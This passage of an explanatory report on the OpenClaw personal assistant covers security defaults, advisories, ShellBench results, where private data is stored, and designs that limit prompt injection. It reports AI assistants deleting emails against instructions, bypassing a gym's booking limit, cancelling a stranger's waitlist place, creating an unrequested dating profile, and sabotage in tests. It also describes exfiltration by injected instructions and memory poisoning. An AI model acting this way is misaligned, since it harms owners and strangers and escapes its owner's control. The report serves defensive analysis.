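OpenClaw 2.0 made setup easier and stricter. In *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the installer stops if the chosen settings would open the gateway to a network without a login. This should prevent some exposed panels like those the scans found. The installer also searches the computer for the owner's existing AI accounts, such as a ChatGPT or Claude login, and saves the chosen one after testing that it works. This speeds up setup, but new owners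 may think less carefully about which account they let the assistant use.

Version 2.0 also lets several people work in one session. The owner chooses whether each person can read, make suggestions or take part directly. Pogorelec notes that the developers don't regard these controls as a security boundary, so people in a session still need to trust each other.

Critics of the defaults mainly object that the release left the sandbox off and still lets a new installation run commands without asking. OpenClaw calls its defaults conservative and tells owners who keep them that they are "in good shape". It is referring to the limits on who can reach the assistant, and pairing codes, restricted group chats and a local gateway are cautious settings. The critics are concerned with what the assistant can do once a message or web page has misled it, and the defaults let it do nearly anything at that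 point.

Steinberger's reply to an earlier study has the same gap. In *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents over two weeks and caused serious failures. Steinberger objects that they gave the agents administrator rights and switched off safeguards, then presented the results as typical for ordinary users. His point about administrator rights is fair. But he also lists the broad shell access and the lack of a sandbox, which are both defaults for ordinary owners.

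### Open code and old copies

Because the code is public, people outside the project can look for faults and propose repairs. In mid-February, Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* said that very few people were auditing the software for security, although AISLE sells such audits and had an interest in saying so. The hundreds of advisories published since then show that this changed quickly. Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers, NVIDIA has contributed engineers, and automatic scanners check new code before the project accepts it. Outsiders cannot inspect the source code of closed products such as Dots and Muse, so a low number of published faults would be little evidence that those products are secure.

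Attackers can read the code as well, and each fix shows them where to look. Researchers recovered the faulty code for 446 of the 602 advisories, usually by finding the change that fixed the flaw and taking the version just before it. They did this to test scanning tools, but an attacker could use the same public records to learn how to break into any copy whose owner hasn't updated. With a hosted assistant, the company can fix the flaw for everyone at once by updating its servers.

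OpenClaw's owners have had many updates to install. Before version 2.0, most releases came within a day or two of the previous one, according to Rudolph. The long-term support releases should make updating easier, and they also included the audit's fixes, so owners could get these without moving to 2.0. That was useful because 2.0 moves all stored conversations into a database. An owner who goes back to an older version has to restore the old records with a special tool and can't see the newer conversations there. Pogorelec advises making a backup and testing it before upgrading. Cautious owners may well put off such an update and so go without its security fixes.

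Public code also leads to copies that the project can't update. Cochran counted about 81,000 forks, or separate editable copies, of OpenClaw by 26 August. Most are probably idle, but anyone who runs one has to bring in each security fix from the main project.

The number of people running old versions is hard to estimate. The closest figure comes from SecurityScorecard, which in February judged that attackers could run code on 12,812 of its 28,663 exposed addresses, or 45%. This was less than two weeks after the fix for the token flaw, so many owners might not have updated yet. *ASTELD* reports that attackers could use known methods to take over more than 15,000 of about 500,000 installations, or roughly 3%. The two totals probably include different kinds of installation, so the fall from 45% to 3% doesn't mean that owners have become much better at updating. Both also leave out assistants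 that run only on a home computer. Those are harder for a stranger to reach, but the token flaw worked on them too, and an owner who installed OpenClaw that January and never updated it still has the flaw.

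## Unwanted actions with no attacker involved

An assistant can harm its owner or other people even when nobody attacks it and its software has no security flaw. The known cases have four causes, sometimes in combination. The software may lose an instruction when it shortens a long context. The model may pursue a goal past limits set by the owner or someone else. It may guess what the owner would want and act on the guess. Or it may make an ordinary mistake with a tool that has irreversible effects.

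### An instruction lost from the context

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The assistant had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. On her real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails without asking, according to TechBriefly (2026).

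Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. The model probably retained the task of clearing out the inbox but not the condition attached to it. Weeks of success with the test inbox couldn't have revealed the problem, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

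Yue wasn't sure this was the whole cause. She had already deleted every line telling the assistant to be proactive that she could find in its instruction files, but thought she might have missed one. That could explain why the model went ahead instead of asking.

She couldn't stop the deletion from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini running the assistant. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* mentions repeated commands to stop. Reports disagree about the damage. The database records only that the assistant "attempted" to delete emails, while Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling an industry congress in March that it had deleted the entire inbox.

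### A goal pursued past its limits

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on Andrew Bird, a software developer who ran OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6. Bird asked the assistant to book a gym class, and it found a way to book months further ahead than the gym's website allowed. Bird was fourth on a waitlist and asked whether the assistant could move him up, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026). The assistant cancelled the first person's place on the list, which moved Bird to third.

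ABC relied on chat logs and screenshots that Bird supplied, and some online commentators doubted the story, so it is useful that the security firm Aikido tested whether the same model would behave this way in an imitation of the gym's system.

Aikido's imitation had the two flaws described in the news report. The web page offered classes only seven days ahead, but the server behind it accepted any date. The server also let any member cancel other members' reservations, because it didn't check who had made them. The assistant could examine the interface between the page and the server and send its own requests to the server directly. Aikido held ten conversations, with 1,130 messages and tool calls in total, using OpenClaw 2026.4.1 and Opus 4.6 with extended thinking off.

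Opus 4.6 bypassed the seven-day limit in nine of the ten runs, five times after only one message from the user. In two runs it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking before stopping on its own. In one of these, the booking system immediately gave the place to the next person on the waitlist. The model wrote afterwards, "I shouldn't have tested that on a real reservation."

The wording of the requests probably had a large effect. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026), all ten opening prompts directed the model to examine the site's interface or backend, and several mentioned the seven-day restriction while asking for consistent bookings. None asked it to exploit a flaw, but a user who mentions a restriction and asks the assistant to study the server comes close to asking for a way around it. Aikido published no comparison with a plain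 request such as "book me into Tuesday's class", for which the rate could be much lower. The reported results also don't show whether explicitly telling the model to respect the gym's rules would have made a difference.

Ten runs are too few to estimate the cancellation rate precisely, since two cancellations in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. Aikido also sampled the model's behaviour at 16 decision points. The most common choice had an average probability of 96.38%, so the model's choices at those points weren't mainly due to chance.

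Aikido researcher Oliver Smith suggests that safeguards may react too strongly to explicit requests and too weakly to indirect ones, or that models may stop taking ethics into account over a long series of tool calls. Either explanation would fit these results. Asking a model to cancel a stranger's booking is obviously improper, but a user who asks for a better place on the list leaves the model to find the method, and the improper step may look like one more technical check.

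### A guess about what the owner would want

Jack Luo, a computer science student, said he set up his OpenClaw assistant to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for AI agents, such as Moltbook. He later discovered that, without his asking, it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for their owners, and was screening possible matches. News reports covered the case in February 2026.

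The assistant arguably stayed within the literal instruction, since MoltMatch is a platform for agents and Luo had told it to explore. Few people would consider that permission to look for a partner for them, but the model had to infer where the permission ended. Luo also said the profile didn't portray him authentically. A wrong guess like this also affects other people, because anyone who read the profile had reason to think Luo had approved it.

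More information about the owner might help the assistant guess better, but could also make it more willing to guess. If its memory records that Luo is single, a dating profile may seem more reasonable. It is safer for the assistant to ask before doing anything publicly in the owner's name, even if the owner's general instructions seem to cover it.

### A mistake that nobody can reverse

In the gym case, the model described the cancellation as a test. The mistake was testing on a real person's place. Information Age reported that when Bird asked the assistant to put the person back, it said it couldn't. The gym's software had let it remove a stranger from the list but did not let it add them back.

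Many tools make actions easier to take than to undo. A payment takes seconds, but recovering the money may depend on whether the recipient agrees to return it. If an assistant confuses two suppliers and pays the wrong one, the money may be unrecoverable by the time the owner notices.

### How often assistants get everyday tasks wrong

ShellBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, gives some idea of how common such mistakes are. It comes from the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners, including the data company Parsewave and the University of California, Berkeley. To create it, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants into groups and built 100 tasks from the patterns they found. Each task has a short request and a folder of realistic files, typically nearly 200, including emails, receipts, spreadsheets and outdated records.

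In one task, the assistant has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that it's closed for a private party that evening. Another restaurant has a free table, but at a more distant branch.

Ten tasks have automatic tests. For the other 90, a language model judges the result against 721 criteria, of which 340 concern correctness and 381 safety. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. The larger edition of the study tests 19 models in five agent programs, leaving out one combination. Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three effort settings, for a total of 84,600 attempts. The table shows pass rates for some of the models.

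| Model | In OpenClaw | Average across agent programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.6% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.4% | 37.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.3% | 18.8% |

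Results depended far more on the model than on the agent program, and the agent programs' averages were all between 42.2% and 44.7%. Among the top models, price was a poor guide to quality. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra achieved almost the same result, but Sol cost about 19 cents per attempt and Astra cost $1.10.

Failed attempts were often harmless. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because the answer didn't name the files it relied on. Naming sources helps an owner check the work, and 77 of the tasks require it. But a pass rate of 62.5% doesn't mean the assistant would have made the wrong choice more than a third of the time.

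The safety criteria are more relevant to unwanted actions. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of the 53,100 attempts in the first edition, which covered 12 models, failed at least one safety check. *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 otherwise correct attempts, or about one in ten. Some of these failures involved recommending payments. These figures include some failures caused by phishing emails or malicious instructions that the task authors had planted, so the rate without any attacker would be lower.

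ShellBench also measured consistency. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times. Both figures describe the same three attempts, so the model didn't get worse, although Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, presents them as accuracy falling from 75% to 49% when the test was repeated.

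The failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. Roughly half of the tasks worked in all three attempts, a quarter never worked, and a quarter worked only sometimes. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a 62.5% pass rate would succeed at least once in about 95% of cases and all three times in about 24%, but the real figures are much closer together. Tasks that work only sometimes are more dangerous than tasks that never work, which an owner will soon notice, because an assistant can do them well in a trial and then fail when it matters. Part of this variation may come from the judge, which graded each attempt only once.

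The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the highest-scoring models, so it may have favoured its own style of answer. Several authors maintain OpenClaw, but it ranked in the middle of the five programs, so favouritism towards it is less of a worry.

### Whether newer models keep to their limits

Newer models don't always do better on ShellBench. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 3.7 points below GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 6.7 points below GPT-6.1 Sol. These are overall scores, though, and a model can lose points for leaving out a file name even when it stays within its instructions.

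Anthropic had reported signs of the problem before releasing Opus 4.6. The model's system card, quoted by The Hacker News, mentions an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", where the model sometimes took risky actions without asking for permission. Anthropic judged that this wasn't serious enough to affect the release. The same card reports that the model wrongly refused only 0.04% of a set of difficult but harmless requests, compared with 0.83% for Opus 4.5 and 8.50% for Sonnet 4.5. Fewer wrongful refusals benefit owners, but training a model to refuse less may also make it less likely to pause when a reasonable request leads to an unreasonable step. Both trends appeared in Opus 4.6, although that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

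Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to sabotage the work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from what the paper calls overeagerness, taking a role too far or pursuing a goal too hard. Because the scenarios encouraged misbehaviour, the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But even at a low rate, an assistant that starts dozens of turns a day can eventually cause trouble.

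Models can also misjudge where their limits are. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, after a configuration error left a supposedly sealed test environment connected to the internet. TechRepublic concludes that access limits need to be enforced, not just stated in a prompt.

### Limits stored outside the context

Yue stated her condition only in the conversation, so it was lost when compaction removed that part. If she had put it in AGENTS.md, the software would have added it to the context again after compaction. This would probably have saved her emails, although the model could still have disregarded the rule.

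A technical limit works regardless of what the model retains. If the assistant's login had allowed it to read mail but not delete it, the assistant could not have deleted anything. Requiring approval for every deletion would also have worked, provided Yue read the prompts. With a read-only login, the owner has to do the deleting, which is reasonable for someone who only asked for suggestions.

The gym case is harder for the assistant's owner to prevent. The assistant needed permission to make bookings, and the gym's server let the same account cancel other people's places. Bird could have confined the assistant to the gym's ordinary web pages, where the seven-day limit applied, but only by also blocking its other tools from contacting the gym, since an assistant with a shell can write its own requests. The proper fix was for the gym's server to check the date of each reservation and who held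 it.

In Luo's case, a list of permitted network addresses, like the one in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, would have blocked the dating site until he approved it. A rule against opening accounts in his name would be more precise but harder to enforce, because software can't easily distinguish signing up for a website from filling in any other form.

### Undo and delay

Many mail services keep deleted messages in a bin for some weeks before erasing them. If the assistant's mail tool can move messages to the bin but can't empty it, a mass deletion is inconvenient but reversible during that time. Files are also recoverable if the assistant moves them to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or if the owner keeps backups that the assistant can't change.

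Undo works only on systems the owner controls. It couldn't have restored the stranger's place on the gym's waitlist, and removing Luo's dating profile wouldn't make people forget what they had read.

In those cases a delay would be more useful. The software could hold certain actions for an hour, notify the owner, and carry them out if nobody objects. Yue, who was watching, could have cancelled the deletions. Bird and Luo could have stopped the cancellation and the profile, but only if they had read the message in time. A delay also interferes with urgent work, such as booking a class that may fill up, so the owner would want to delay cancellations and let bookings through.

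Unlike an approval prompt, a delay lets routine work continue if the owner doesn't respond, but it also lets mistakes go ahead.

### Spending caps

The programmer Willison (2026) titled an October post "We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything". A cap limits how much an assistant can lose through a mistaken payment or a task it keeps repeating. It's most reliable if the bank or payment service enforces it, for example through a prepaid card, because the assistant can't change that limit by editing its own settings. The cap should cover the total for a day or month as well as each payment, because the assistant could repeat a small mistake many times.

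A spending cap wouldn't have prevented the email deletion, the gym cancellation or the dating profile, since none of them depended on spending money. But owners could also cap how often an assistant takes other kinds of action. If the mail tool had allowed only 20 deletions an hour, Yue would have lost about 20 messages before the assistant had to stop. Limits like this wouldn't prevent a single serious action, such as removing one person from a waitlist.

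### A stop command that works from a phone

A stop message is of little use if the assistant receives it as ordinary chat. The model may not receive it until the current step has finished, and may then misunderstand or ignore it. A dependable stop command has to work without the model. The gateway should recognise the command on arrival, end the current turn, shut down any program the assistant has started, and cancel waiting tasks. It should also suspend scheduled jobs, which could otherwise start the same work again.

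Such a command would have spared Yue the run to her computer and saved whatever emails were left. It can't help if a single request deletes everything at once or if the gateway has stopped responding, so an owner also needs a way to cut off access from outside the assistant. Some mail services let people withdraw a connected program's permission in their account settings, which they can open on a phone. This works even if the assistant ignores every message, but only if the assistant connects through such a permission and not through a browser where the owner is signed in.

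Someone also has to notice the problem while it's happening. Yue was watching as her emails disappeared, but Bird found out about the cancelled place from the assistant's report, and Luo discovered his dating profile after the assistant had started screening matches.

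## What private data the assistant holds and who can reach it

Suppose a heart clinic emails the owner to confirm an appointment, and the owner asks the assistant over Telegram to add it to the calendar. Afterwards, the clinic's name may be in eight places besides the mailbox, some of them not on the owner's computer.

### Where one appointment ends up

The mail tool fetches the email, and the software adds it to the context. If a company hosts the model, that company receives the whole message, the memory files, and anything else the mail search returned. The assistant's reply goes back through Telegram, which keeps a copy of the chat.

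The session transcript on the owner's disk records the email as tool output. OpenClaw masks transcript text that matches known patterns for secrets, but a clinic's name matches none. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* warns that transcripts can still include pasted secrets and file contents, and that any program or user with access to the transcript files can read them.

The model may also add a line about the appointment to the day's notes. Dreaming should keep the email itself out of MEMORY.md, because it came from outside. But OpenClaw labels anything the owner types in a trusted chat as the owner's own, so an appointment the owner keeps mentioning can qualify for long-term memory.

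The search index holds another copy of the notes. To search by meaning, the software cuts the notes into pieces and stores each piece with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the piece's meaning. Many owners use an online service to compute embeddings, and that service also receives the notes.

| Where the appointment is | Who can read it | How long it stays by default | Whether the owner can delete it |
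|---|---|---|---|
| Context sent to a hosted model | The model's provider | Depends on the provider | Only if the provider allows it |
| Chat app | People in the chat, and often the app's operator | Depends on the app | Depends on the app |
| Calendar | The calendar company and anyone who shares the calendar | Until someone deletes it | Yes |
| Session transcript | Programs running under the owner's account | No age limit for ordinary conversations | Yes, but an archive remains |
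| Software logs | The same programs | A day or more in the February version | Yes |
| Daily notes, MEMORY.md, USER.md | The same programs, and the model | Until someone edits them | Yes, by hand |
| Search index | The same programs | Until the owner clears or rebuilds it | Yes |
| Backups | Anyone who can open them | Until the owner deletes them | Yes, one at a time |

### Why deleting the email leaves the copies

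Deleting the email leaves these copies intact, because each is stored separately. If the owner also deletes the conversation with the assistant, the software saves a compressed archive of the transcript, which by default has no expiry date, according to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*. It removes the oldest archives only when an agent's session data exceeds 10 gigabytes, which could take years for an owner who mostly exchanges text.

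The same page lists a 30-day cutoff for old sessions. For ordinary conversations, the cutoff only moves the session out of the main list and does not delete the transcript. Owners can set an expiry date for the archives of deleted sessions.

Memory has its own delete command, "forget". According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the owner picks a session, and the software removes the memory entries it has traced to that session, the matching parts of the search index, and any lines in the memory files that quote the session exactly. It also prevents dreaming from relearning the same things from that session.

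The command does not delete the original transcript, the backups or the memories of any other agents. It can also miss a note that the model wrote in its own words, such as "cardiologist on Tuesday". It removes an entire entry even if only part of it came from the conversation being deleted, so the owner may lose something useful. A preview shows what the command would remove, but OpenClaw warns that an empty preview is "not a certificate that no related information remains."

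According to OpenClaw, forgetting also doesn't guarantee physical erasure of the underlying storage, so someone with the right tools might still recover text from the disk. An owner who wants the appointment gone has to use the command to forget it, read through the notes for paraphrases, delete the transcript and its archive, clear the chat and the calendar, and go through every backup. Even then, the owner can't delete the copy held by the model's provider.

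### What an investigator can recover

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) forensically examined OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3, a version from early February. They installed it on a Linux virtual machine, copied the whole disk after each action, and compared the copies to see which files had changed. Nearly all the changed files were in .openclaw, a hidden folder in the user's home folder.

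| File or folder | What someone can recover from it |
|---|---|
| openclaw.json and its older copies | Settings and permissions, how they changed, and the Telegram access token |
| credentials | Logins for chat apps such as WhatsApp |
| auth-profiles.json | Access keys for model providers |
| devices and identity | Paired phones and computers, with their keys |
| workspace | The assistant's persona, the owner's profile, long-term memory and daily notes |
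| memory | The search index, including pieces of the notes |
| sessions | Messages, tool calls and their results, with times |
| media/inbound | Photos, voice notes and files sent to the assistant |
| cron | Scheduled jobs and a record of each run |

The transcripts held the most private data, including material the user had not seen in the chat. If the assistant reads a long email from a clinic and replies only "Tuesday at nine", the transcript can hold the full email. With some models, it also holds the model's reasoning or a summary of it.

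An investigator can also use transcripts to reconstruct older versions of a memory file, including lines the owner has since removed, because transcripts record the model's edits. Deleted transcripts were even easier to recover because OpenClaw had only renamed the files. Gruber and Hilgert published a free tool that extracts and connects these records automatically.

OpenClaw didn't save the exact context the model received at each step, so an investigator can't be sure what information the model had when it acted. The same request also didn't always leave the same traces. For example, a request for a reminder could create a scheduled job or change HEARTBEAT.md.

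Current versions of OpenClaw keep transcripts and model logins in databases, so some file names in the table are out of date, but the content is much the same. OpenClaw now archives deleted conversations instead of renaming their files, and the archives are just as useful to a thief.

### Why a thief would want the folder

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords and files from an infected computer and sends them to criminals. In February 2026, the security firm Hudson Rock reported one that had taken a victim's OpenClaw files. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack*, researchers believed it was a variant of Vidar. It collected files and folders whose names or contents suggested secrets, including the assistant's folder, but hadn't been built to look for OpenClaw.

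The thief got the gateway's access token and the private key that identifies the victim's device, along with SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md. Hudson Rock calls the memory files a blueprint of the victim's life and says they likely include private messages and upcoming calendar events.

An assistant's folder can hold access tokens for several services, while a stolen password usually opens only one account. The tokens come from logins the owner has already completed, so a thief may be able to use them without the password or the second proof of identity that many services require. The assistant's notes also help the thief decide how to use the tokens. For example, someone who knows the name of the owner's clinic, the date of an appointment and how the owner writes to the receptionist can send a convincing fake invoice. Even after the owner changes passwords and cancels the tokens, the thief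 still has any medical history recorded in the notes.

A stolen gateway token is less useful if the gateway accepts only local connections, because a thief elsewhere can't reach the gateway directly. Hudson Rock, which sells information about infostealers, reports a single victim and doesn't say what the thief did with the files. It expects malware makers to add features that target OpenClaw, as they have done for the Chrome browser and Telegram. That seems likely, since the name and layout of OpenClaw's folder are public.

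OpenClaw has stored most of this data as readable text, which helps anyone who steals it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rates the unencrypted storage of tokens and keys as a critical threat and recommends using the operating system's password store instead. OpenClaw can now fetch some keys from a separate secret store, but the notes remain ordinary text because both the owner and the model need to read them.

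Before OpenClaw version 2026.2.17, other users of the same computer could also read the transcripts, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33572* (2026). Stricter file permissions fix that, but they don't stop malware running under the owner's account from reading them. Disk encryption, which OpenClaw recommends, protects the files if a laptop is stolen while switched off, but they are readable whenever the owner is using the machine.

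### The Moltbook database

Private data can also leak from services that an assistant joins. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz looked at Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and found a way into its whole database within minutes. The site's public code contained a database key, which is normal for this kind of database as long as separate rules limit what the key can open. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, those rules were missing, so anyone on the internet could read and change the data without logging in.

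The database held access tokens for all 1.5 million registered agents, which belonged to about 17,000 people. With an agent's token, a stranger could post and send messages as that agent. The database also exposed around 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations included OpenAI access keys in plain text, which could have let a stranger use the accounts those keys belonged to.

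A Moltbook token doesn't give access to its owner's computer. Being able to change posts was probably more dangerous than having a token, because assistants read those posts and a stranger could have added hidden instructions to popular ones. Wiz tested whether it could change posts by editing one after Moltbook had fixed the first vulnerability.

Moltbook fixed everything within a little over three hours of the first message. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault, so others could have as well, but Wiz doesn't report any misuse. On their own machines, owners could have prevented the exposure only by keeping their assistants from joining Moltbook or from sharing keys in messages.

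### Other people's messages

The assistant stores messages from people who didn't agree to it, such as a clinic's receptionist or friends who write to the owner. Gruber and Hilgert found that the transcript of a Telegram chat could include the sender's display name, username and account number next to each message. Senders aren't told about this, and if a hosted model processes their messages, they don't know which company received them.

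OpenClaw labels messages from other people in group chats as untrusted, which should keep them out of long-term memory. This protects the owner from planted text more than it protects the senders, because their messages are still in the transcript.

Suppose a friend asks the owner to delete everything the assistant has stored about them. The forget command can select sessions the friend took part in, but it doesn't search the notes for the friend's name. A message in which the owner's sister discusses the friend's divorce would be in a different session, so the owner would have to find it by hand. Data-protection law may give the friend a right to request deletion, but that is little help to people who don't know the assistant has stored data about them.

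Commercial products also store other people's messages. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for workplace chats, includes messages from guests in its transcripts, and Anthropic treats these messages as the customer organisation's data. An organisation on the Enterprise plan can set a period after which inactive sessions and their transcripts become eligible for deletion, but guests depend on the organisation to do so.

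### Memories in the wrong setting

The assistant can also reveal a fact to the wrong person without anyone stealing it. For example, the owner might tell the assistant about the appointment in private, and a week later a colleague in a group chat might ask why the owner is away on Tuesday. If the appointment is in the model's context, the model has to infer that it shouldn't give the real reason.

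OpenClaw's default instructions keep MEMORY.md out of group chats, and according to OpenClaw, memory search now stays within the same agent's private conversations. But USER.md, which includes the owner's relationships and current projects, loads in every session. If several people share one agent, memory search may also return one person's private conversations to another.

*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that serve several users, measured how much memory adds to this problem. Without memory, 14.9–28.0% of the checks found information somewhere a user wasn't meant to see it, compared with 35.6–50.0% when the assistants had both private and shared memory. Switching memory off has a drawback, because memory also made the agents' work more complete by 14 to 25 percentage points. Part of the leakage just moved into memory, because the agents read facts there instead of asking each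 other for them.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule that doesn't depend on the model's discretion. The software records who was present when it saved each memory. Let Aud(F) be the people present when it recorded fact F, and V(C) the people who can see the current conversation C. The software adds F to the context only if

V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

The assistant can use a fact only if everyone in the current conversation was present when it learned that fact. When only the owner is present, the assistant can therefore use every fact. In a private chat with Bob, it can use facts from any group that included Bob, but it can't tell that group what Bob said privately. If the software can't determine who is present, it uses only public facts.

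In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. This mainly confirms that the code applies the rule correctly, because the outcome doesn't depend on a model. The rule also blocks some harmless uses. For example, if the owner tells Alice and Bob the same news separately, the assistant can't mention it when all three are talking. An assistant with shell access could also bypass the rule by opening the memory files directly, unless the owner blocks that too.

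### Secrets that no single note contains

Notes can reveal more together than separately. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example close to the one above. A user asks the assistant to note the date of an appointment in one session, and mentions the code they used to book it in another. Later the assistant comes across a public directory in which that code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When the user asks for a packing list, the assistant could mention the counselling, which the user never told it about.

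The researchers built 288 invented cases of this kind, in which the full history reveals a secret but no single session does. They gave the histories to six memory systems and then set an ordinary task that didn't require the secret, such as writing to a landlord's office about a changed payment date. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had instructions not to volunteer private facts, but it revealed the secret in 5.9% of cases with the memory system LangMem, in 13.9% with A-Mem, and in 22.9% when it received the complete history instead of selected memories.

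A case counted only if the model named the right person, service, place and date in at least two of three attempts, so the figures leave out partial leaks. LangMem's rate was low because, in about 40% of trials, the memories it supplied didn't include all the facts that made up the secret. Every case contained a secret to find, so the results don't show how often such leaks would happen to a real owner.

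A filter that checks each note before saving it would miss these secrets, because a date or a booking code is harmless by itself. Yang and colleagues found that removing links between notes, such as a shared code, could change whether the model revealed the secret, even with every separate fact still visible. This suggests keeping unrelated parts of the owner's life in separate memories. OpenClaw's standard setup instead gathers facts about the owner into one profile. OpenClaw can also import memories that Codex, Claude Code and Hermes have saved on the same computer, leaving the originals in place.

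### Whether running locally means private

When the assistant uses a hosted model, its files stay on the user's machine, but the text the model processes goes to the model's provider. This includes text from the checks the assistant runs every half hour without a user request.

In a fully local setup, the model also runs on the owner's hardware. The owner needs local fallback models too, and either a local service for the search index or keyword search only. The model's provider can then no longer read about the appointment, but the mail company, Telegram and the calendar company still can, and an infostealer can still find the same folder.

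Models run on a user's own computer are considerably less capable than the best hosted models. In ShellBench, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer relative of the open-weight Kimi K3, passed about three-fifths as many attempts as the best hosted models. Most home computers can run only much smaller models. Qwen3.5-9B, which many of them can run, completed between 13.5% and 20.1% of the tasks in the test of hidden secrets. The researchers had switched off its reasoning and kept its answers short, so it could probably do better.

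A local model may also be easier to deceive. Google DeepMind's adaptive attackers succeeded in nearly every scenario against the open-weight models and far less often against the hosted Gemini 4 Argon, although some hosted models did as badly as the open-weight ones.

The owner is therefore choosing between two risks. Using a resistant hosted model lets a known company see the appointment, while using a weak local model avoids that but makes it more likely that a stranger's email will get the assistant to send the appointment out. *ASTELD* found that none of the eight agent platforms it compared both ran locally and had the level of security that large companies expect.

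Whether a local model keeps data more private depends mostly on what the assistant reads. If an owner uses it only to organise their own medical notes, with no mail, web or chat groups connected, strangers have almost no way to reach the model, so the owner can accept a weaker one. If the assistant reads incoming mail all day, strangers can reach the model, and a weaker local one could easily make the same notes less private.

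## Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, so some designers assume this will happen and restrict what the assistant can do afterwards. An email asking for the owner's bank statements does no harm if the assistant that reads it can't open them or can't send them anywhere.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal an owner's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker needs the first to have something to steal, the second to get an instruction to the model, and the third to receive the data.

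A single tool can supply all three parts of the trifecta. An ordinary email login gives the assistant access to a private inbox, exposes it to text from strangers and lets it send messages. The ability to send data out is the easiest part to overlook. If a chat app loads images automatically, the model can put stolen text in an image's web address, and the app sends that text to the attacker's server when it requests the image. Willison advises people who combine tools from different makers to avoid the trifecta entirely, since no single maker can protect the combination.

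Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes things or communicates with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or they have to be checked in another reliable way. Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it includes changes such as deleting files, so the rule also covers an email written to make the agent destroy data.

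An agent can change its pair of properties partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. It can't safely regain that ability in the same session because the text from the web is still in its context. Meta lists problems the rule doesn't solve, including the agent's own mistakes, false statements in its replies, and people who approve a request without reading it.

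### Persistent memory as a fourth element

Meta's rule applies to one session at a time, but persistent memory carries text from one session into the next. For example, an assistant without access to the bank could read a stranger's email on Monday and save a line from it to memory. On Tuesday, a session that can make payments but doesn't read email could load that line. Together the two sessions complete the attack, even though each seems to follow the rule.

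For this reason, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) proposes persistent memory as a fourth element. The company, which sells security products, argues that an attacker can plant harmless-looking pieces of an attack in memory for the assistant to combine later.

The other three abilities are enough for a theft within one session, so memory isn't a fourth requirement. Memory matters more for deciding which sessions have property A. A session that loads notes that came from strangers' mail has untrusted content in its context even if it never opens the inbox.

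### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, which lets an assistant use all three abilities in one task but controls how data moves between them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

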